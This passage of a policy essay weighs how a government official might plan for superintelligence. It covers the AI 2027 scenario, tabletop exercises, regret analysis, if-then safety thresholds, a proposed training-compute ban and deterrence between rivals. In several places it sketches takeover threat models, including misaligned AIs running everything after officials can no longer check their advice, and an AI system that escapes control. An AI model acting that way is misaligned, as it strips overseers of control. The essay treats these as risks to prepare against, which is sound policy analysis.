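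However, 11% is the probability of that particular scenario. If the same result could come about in other ways, its total probability is higher. AI 2027's ending, for example, could still happen even though nobody will ever steal a model called Agent-2. Someone who wanted to dismiss the danger could make the opposite mistake by splitting one route to disaster into ten steps, multiplying their probabilities, and treating the result as the total risk.

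### Looking for gaps in a plan

The best reply to the psychologists is that a scenario can be useful without being probable. A hospital that rehearses a power cut at 3 a.m. during a snowstorm does so to find out whether the night staff know where the generator is, not because it predicts one. It could learn the same thing by rehearsing many other emergencies.

Writing AI 2027 exposed a gap like this in the team's thinking. They tried for some time to write an ending in which people needed much more than two or three months to make AI safe and still succeeded. Lifland told Filan that they couldn't make it realistic, because it required more cooperation between countries and companies than they could believe. In the hopeful ending they published, people have only a few months and are partly lucky. This doesn't prove that a longer pause is impossible, since other writers might have found a convincing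 way to get one. But it showed that a plan for a long pause would have to justify the assumption that rival powers would agree to it and keep the agreement.

Companies have used scenarios this way for decades. In the early 1970s, planners at Shell, led by Pierre Wack, described futures in which oil exporters restricted supply and prices rose sharply. Shell's managers later credited this work with helping them respond to the 1973 oil crisis. This is encouraging, but people have more reason to remember one famous success than scenarios that prepared a company for the wrong crisis.

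Experiments on scenario planning are small and give mixed results. Paul Schoemaker found in 1993 that management students who worked with scenarios gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities, which is useful because people's ranges are usually too narrow. In 2013 Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf found that a scenario exercise made students less likely to change their choice when someone described the same options differently. But when Philip Tetlock asked political experts to think through many possible futures for Canada and Japan, they gave the alternatives probabilities that added up to well over 100%. Scenarios seem to make people less sure of a single forecast while making each imagined future look too likely. None of this research shows that organisations using scenarios make better decisions years later, which would be much harder to test.

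### Acting the scenario out

In a tabletop exercise, different people play the different parties, so nobody has to guess alone how the others will react. Kesten Green compared this kind of role-playing with ordinary prediction. He gave people descriptions of real conflicts, mostly obscure or disguised, and asked them to pick the decision the parties had made. Game theorists who only read the descriptions were right about 32% of the time, little better than chance. Groups of students who acted out the conflicts reached the real decision about 62% of the time.

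Intelligence Rising is the best-documented exercise of this kind about advanced AI. Teams run governments and AI companies over several simulated years, choosing policies and deciding which technologies to develop, while facilitators work out the results. In 2024 the people who ran it described patterns from 43 games. Races between teams tended to make the situation unstable. Teams often made international agreements but had trouble maintaining them, and poor computer security repeatedly changed the course of a game.

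These patterns are plausible, but they partly depend on the game's rules. If the designers give a large reward to whoever develops a technology first, the teams will probably race. The findings are also the facilitators' impressions, and there was no comparison group that planned without the game.

The think tank RAND uses a different design called "The Day After", which it developed in the 1990s for nuclear and cyber crises. Participants act as senior US officials in the middle of a future emergency, then return to the present and discuss what the government should have done beforehand. In one of RAND's recent AI exercises, participants faced widespread cyberattacks and did not know who was responsible. Their choices depended heavily on whether they blamed a foreign state, terrorists or an AI system that had escaped control. The official therefore needs a way to identify the attacker quickly,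 which would be useful even if the attacks in her own emergency were quite different.

Green's results suggest that people can play other people reasonably well, but give no reason to think that a person can play a superintelligence. A participant might surprise everyone in the room, but only with a trick that a person could think of in an afternoon. These exercises are therefore more informative about how ministers, generals and company directors would behave in a crisis than about the system that caused it.

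### Whether fear helps

The forum poster who wanted superintelligence to be a more concrete idea would probably prefer AI 2027 to a definition. Lifland and his colleagues hoped for that reaction. He told Filan that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument and that people are more likely to finish it. AI 2027 did attract attention, and the AI Futures Project says on its blog that Kokotajlo testified to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026.

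Fear can change what people do as well as what they notice. In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined studies of frightening messages, covering about 27,000 participants. The messages had a modest effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour, and worked better when they told people what they could do about the danger. Most of these studies were about personal choices, such as whether to have a medical test. An official has to divide a budget between dangers, so fearing one of them more doesn't necessarily improve her decision.

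The most vivid part of a scenario may be the wrong part to plan for. Readers of AI 2027 are likely to remember the biological weapons that kill nearly everyone in 2030, and a frightened minister might put all the money into screening DNA orders. But in the story, people probably lost their last chance to keep control in December 2027, when AI was advising senior officials and nobody could check its work. Lifland said that once misaligned AIs ran everything, the result no longer depended on the weapon, which was just one method they might use. A planner could learn far more from the committee's 6–4 vote, although it is much less frightening.

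The writers also stressed that neither ending was a recommendation and left most of their proposals for later. They published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which they called "The least bad plan we currently know of", in July 2026, 15 months after the scenario. If fear works best when people know what to do, the official should attach specific requests to any frightening scenario she gives the minister.

### Scenarios the official could use

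She should collect probability estimates before anyone reads a scenario, because reading one may change the estimates without adding evidence. She should also ask for counts rather than percentages. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave the second group a higher figure, which is impossible because it is part of the first. When students were asked how many men out of 100 were in each group, only 25% made this error. She might ask her experts to imagine 100 possible futures and estimate how many include the theft of a leading model before 2029, and how many include such a theft that leads to a major attack.

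She could then use the scenario to test her draft with the people who would have to carry it out, including hospital managers and the regulator's lawyers. She should also test the draft against at least one other scenario, to avoid preparing for only one future. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a sceptical response to AI 2027, predicts that nothing particularly scary will happen by the end of 2027 and that AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. She can fund measures that would be useful in both futures without choosing between them, but for any measure that makes sense only in AI 2027, she needs evidence from outside the story.

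The dates are also useful, as long as she checks actual progress against them. If leading companies automate their coding about when the stretched scenario predicts, she has reason to bring her preparations forward. If they are still far from it in 2029, she can relax her timetable. Either way, she will learn how fast AI is approaching the part of the scenario that had to be guessed.

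## Which decisions depend on how superintelligence is conceived

The official now has four sets of advice on her three decisions. It makes more sense to check where the views of superintelligence would lead her to write a different plan before trying to work out which view is right.

| View | How much warning to assume | What to protect first | Where to draw the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the results are predictable | Probably little, so look for signs in systems that experts still understand | Perhaps data centres | Around the system itself, at something measurable before training; Yudkowsky and Soares would ban it |
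| Millions of fast experts | Perhaps a year from the building of new data centres, less if models become more efficient | Data centres, with DNA screening by law | Computing power for training and for running copies |
| A level of performance | Months after models match expert teams in half of the task families | Whatever models are best at attacking, probably software | Training compute decides who needs a licence, and test results decide what it requires |
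| The idea misleads planners | Years for jobs, months for attacks | Hospital and grid software, with DNA screening by law | Around particular uses, such as changing a patient's dose |
| Where they agree | Some dangers could leave only months | Two want DNA screening, and the others give no reason against it | Three can use computing power as a first test |

She can set a warning time without choosing a view, because slow preparations such as her hospital programme have to start now under every view. DNA screening is also an easy decision, because it is cheap.

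Her one large programme, securing the data centres, is a harder case. It makes most sense if a thief would gain something that nobody else has, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect anyone to be able to download a similar model within months. She can estimate that delay from release dates without any idea of superintelligence, but she needs one to decide how much the delay matters. A few months' lead is a nuisance if the stolen model is a somewhat better hacker, but could be decisive if it is far better than any group of experts.

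A regulator can require a licence for large training runs and also regulate what software may do in a hospital, so the disagreement about where to draw the line is less serious than it looks. The main difficulty in doing both is that her staff have limited time.

### An invented example

Suppose the minister can wait, prepare by paying for defences and emergency powers, or join other countries in prohibiting superintelligence. AI might spread slowly, amount to many fast experts, or go far beyond experts. The table gives an invented loss for each combination, where a higher number is worse. The number in brackets is the regret, which is how much worse the option is than the best one in that world.

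| Option | AI spreads slowly | Many fast experts | Far beyond experts | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 (0) | 60 (40) | 100 (90) | 90 |
| Prepare | 10 (10) | 20 (0) | 80 (70) | 70 |
| Prohibit | 40 (40) | 30 (10) | 10 (0) | 40 |

Minimax regret is a rule for people who can't put probabilities on the worlds. They find each option's largest regret and choose the option where that regret is smallest, which here is prohibiting.

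Now suppose an adviser persuades the official that "far beyond experts" is too vague to plan for, and she deletes that column. The largest regrets become 40 for waiting, 10 for preparing and 40 for prohibiting, so under the rule she chooses to prepare. She makes this choice because she changed her mind about which worlds belong in the table, without learning anything new about how each option would turn out.

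That is also the rule's main weakness. A world counts fully once it is in the table, even if its probability is one in a million. An official who is willing to use probabilities can compare average losses instead. Let p be the probability that AI goes far beyond experts, and suppose the other two worlds are equally likely. In those two, prohibiting costs 20 more than preparing on average (35 against 15). If AI goes far beyond experts, prohibiting saves 70. The options are equally good when

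20 × (1 − p) = 70 × p,

which gives p = 2/9, or about 22%. Above that, prohibiting has the lower expected loss. Two ministers who put the probability at 2% and 15% should therefore both prepare, and have no practical reason to settle their disagreement. If one says 15% and the other 30%, they do.

These results depend on the losses assumed. The table assumes that a prohibition would work. If it had an even chance of failing, and failure meant a loss of 100, the average loss from prohibiting in the far-beyond world would rise from 10 to 55. The largest regrets would then be 45 for waiting, 25 for preparing and 40 for prohibiting, so preparing would be the minimax-regret choice. The probability needed to justify prohibiting would double to about 44%. Someone who thinks human extinction deserves a much higher number might raise the losses from waiting and preparing in the far-beyond world tenfold,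 to 1,000 and 800. If the prohibition did work, a probability of about 2.5% would then be enough to justify it.

So the official should argue about a conception of superintelligence only where it would change her choice. Existing plans differ a great deal in how detailed a conception they require.

### Thresholds for one ability at a time

AI companies' safety policies do not need a conception of superintelligence. They usually rely on if-then commitments, which require a company to have certain safeguards in place if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability. A paper from the Carnegie Endowment (2024) discusses such commitments for risks that include cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. According to the paper, even the most powerful models of the time were not yet capable enough to pose catastrophic risks of this kind.

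Two years later, a model crossed one of these thresholds. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework set a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which a model could reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. In September 2026 OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level and said that only a small group of testers would get its full hacking abilities. OpenAI could do both without deciding whether Astra was a superintelligence.

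A speaker in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, sees the main attraction of if-then commitments as not requiring agreement about how fast AI will improve. Arguments about AI policy often turn into a clash of intuitions on that question, but people who disagree about it can still agree on a specific threat, a test for it and what a company must do if a model passes the test.

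A threshold works only if the company is willing to act on it. Anthropic originally pledged in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped this pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The official could fix this by putting thresholds into law.

A more basic objection is that the list fails if it omits the decisive ability. Anyone who accepts Yudkowsky's argument should expect such an omission, because a smarter mind's best option may be one we would not recognise. The LessWrong discussion *smokey this is not nam or already over the red line* includes a related complaint that there will probably be no clear red lines by default, because AI improves unevenly and in many small steps, and there is a very large gap between doing well on benchmarks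 and threatening humanity's survival.

The best reply is that the list doesn't have to name every ability, as long as it covers the ways a system could acquire one. If an unforeseen ability comes from AI improving AI, a threshold for automated research should give a warning beforehand. If a system needs stolen computers to develop the ability, a hacking threshold may do the same. Companies can also add a general safeguard, such as investigating any model that does much better than they forecast. Genewein and colleagues recommend keeping several forecasts of AI progress, tracking the main indicators and revising the forecasts often, which would make such surprises easier to notice.

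This reply is fairly convincing for the next few generations of models. It is weaker if ordinary training can produce a decisive ability without a detectable step in between, which nobody can currently rule out. People who consider that a serious possibility tend to prefer a ban.

### A line without a picture

The Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition on superintelligence had more than 700 signatories when it appeared, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025). They probably don't all imagine superintelligence in the same way, and they didn't need to in order to support a prohibition. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2023) calls superintelligence "by definition unpredictable by us" and argues that people should refuse to build it partly because they can't picture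 what it would do.

A ban needs a limit that inspectors can check. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the chips in a monitored facility.

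This threshold is one-hundredth of the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would forbid new runs of that size. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They also reject delaying a pause, because once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control everyone who runs it as well as everyone who trains a new one.

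Even this limit would not be enough by itself. If algorithms keep becoming about three times as efficient each year, a developer could match a run of 10^24 operations after five years with about 4 × 10^21, which is too little to require approval. A single invention can also bring years of such gains at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of about seven. The treaty would therefore also restrict some AI research, which Scher and colleagues say is normally a bad idea. They think enforcement is possible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do that research. They acknowledge that a limit on training is less effective against models that become more capable by using more computation when they run.

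Some critics would rather build defences than adopt the ban. Scher and colleagues reply that attackers need only one technology that nobody can defend against in time, and that superintelligence would almost certainly supply one. They also argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify the ban. In the invented example, a 10% chance does not justify the ban at the original losses, but more than justifies it if the losses are ten times as large. The argument therefore depends as much on how bad extinction would be, and on how likely the ban is to hold, as on what a superintelligence would be like. Scher and colleagues concede that the ban would sacrifice useful AI, that governments might abuse their new powers, and that there is currently no political will for it.

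The ban would be harder to lift than to impose, because one of the Future of Life Institute's conditions for lifting it is that scientists agree superintelligence can be developed "controllably". People can refuse to build something without knowing how it works, but they need some model of what it would do before they can reasonably call it controllable. A government that signed would be putting off the problem of conceiving of superintelligence, and would need to fund research on that problem while the ban lasted.

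### What can't wait for later AI

Some people who expect superintelligence see little point in preparing for anything except the danger that it will have the wrong aims. They argue that a superintelligence with the wrong aims will take over, so other preparations won't matter, while one with the right aims can solve our remaining problems better than we can. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse answer this argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

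They accept it for some problems. Searching for drug candidates by hand has limited value if AI will soon search far faster, and they would leave most work on nanotechnology until later. But other problems will arrive before any AI can solve them. A politician or company director might use a moderately capable system to seize power. Others could not then use a later, better system to restore the balance, because whoever had seized power would control it.

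Some opportunities also close early. Governments are now setting rules for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many they build later. The last major treaty on outer space has lasted nearly 60 years almost unchanged, so countries may be stuck with whatever they agree next. Many human processes are also slow, however good the advice is. Negotiators take years to agree a treaty, officials need time to learn a subject, and elected leaders normally serve for several years. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the century since 1925 had passed ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours.

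MacAskill and Moorhouse's most original argument concerns agreements that people will sign only while they don't know who will build superintelligence first. Suppose the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it got there first. Either might prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has built superintelligence, it has no reason to sign. But it may have no reason to keep an earlier promise either, and MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that making such promises credible would be very challenging.

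Most of this assumes only that AI can replace human researchers and so greatly speed up technological change. That is close to conceiving of superintelligence as many fast experts, and the argument for starting early would still hold if no AI ever thought in a way that people couldn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most developments could be ones nobody has imagined, and for these they suggest improving how governments make decisions in general. For example, when the paper appeared in 2025, civil servants doing sensitive work in Britain and the United States could not easily use the best public models. A government could change its purchasing and security rules well before it needs the models' advice.

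MacAskill and Moorhouse also worry that if each advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. They propose choosing a trigger beforehand, such as the point when AI has automated half of the work of machine learning researchers. The official could adopt this trigger, but she would have to specify how to count the work. Anthropic's count of the research that Claude "leads" would not be enough, because people still supervise that work.

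### Deterrence between rivals

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a plan that depends much more on how people conceive of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, perhaps even by making their nuclear weapons useless. Its rivals would not trust a promise to use it peacefully and would rather sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and, as a last resort, by attacking the data centres. If every government knows this, each has a reason not to start a project that would provoke the others. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

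To make it more stable, they want governments to agree on how sabotage would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and allow inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary use of AI. They prefer this to a voluntary moratorium because militaries want many of the dangerous abilities, and neither side could be sure the other had stopped.

Deterrence works only if rivals recognise a dangerous project in time. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out that red lines for deterrence should be clear, monitorable and known to the other side. "Superintelligence" is a poor red line because a rival that waits for proof of it will act too late. Hendrycks and colleagues also advise against basing policy on "AGI", and would have governments watch for sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. Their main red line is the last of these,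 which they call an intelligence recursion, where AI develops the next AI by itself rather than helping people do so.

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* warns that a government might miss a real advance, because the chips and data centres it can observe don't show how capable a model is. It might also mistake normal activity for a threat and attack. False alarms could be common even with good spying. Suppose 1 in 50 large AI projects is dangerous, and a spy agency flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones. Nearly three quarters of the projects it flags would then be harmless.

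Deterrence also depends on timing. A key assumption, according to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), is that rivals can detect some level of progress and stop it before it is too late. One critic thinks an intelligence recursion could take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments could agree on an earlier red line if it turned out to be shorter. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the US power grid.

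The comparison with the grid supports their case less than they suggest. An intelligence recursion would happen inside a laboratory, so it would be harder to notice than a national blackout. Even METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, disagreed with Anthropic about how much AI had sped up the company's research, and a foreign spy agency would usually have less information. Full automation should be easier to recognise than a partial speed-up, but by then there might be little time left to respond. Deterrence also gets harder as better hardware and algorithms let developers do more with fewer chips, so *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that deterrence will be temporary. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves hope only that it will last some years, until countries can verify each other's work.

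Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* defines superintelligence for this debate as a system that exceeds human capabilities in all strategically important domains. The definition suits decisions about deterrence because it leaves out abilities with no strategic importance, such as writing novels. But deterrence also requires governments to believe that such a system is possible and would be decisive. A government that saw AI as a normal technology would have little reason to sabotage a foreign laboratory, and a rival that didn't expect sabotage would have little reason to hold back. An official who relied on deterrence would therefore need to find out how analysts in the rival capital conceive of superintelligence, as well as forming her own view.
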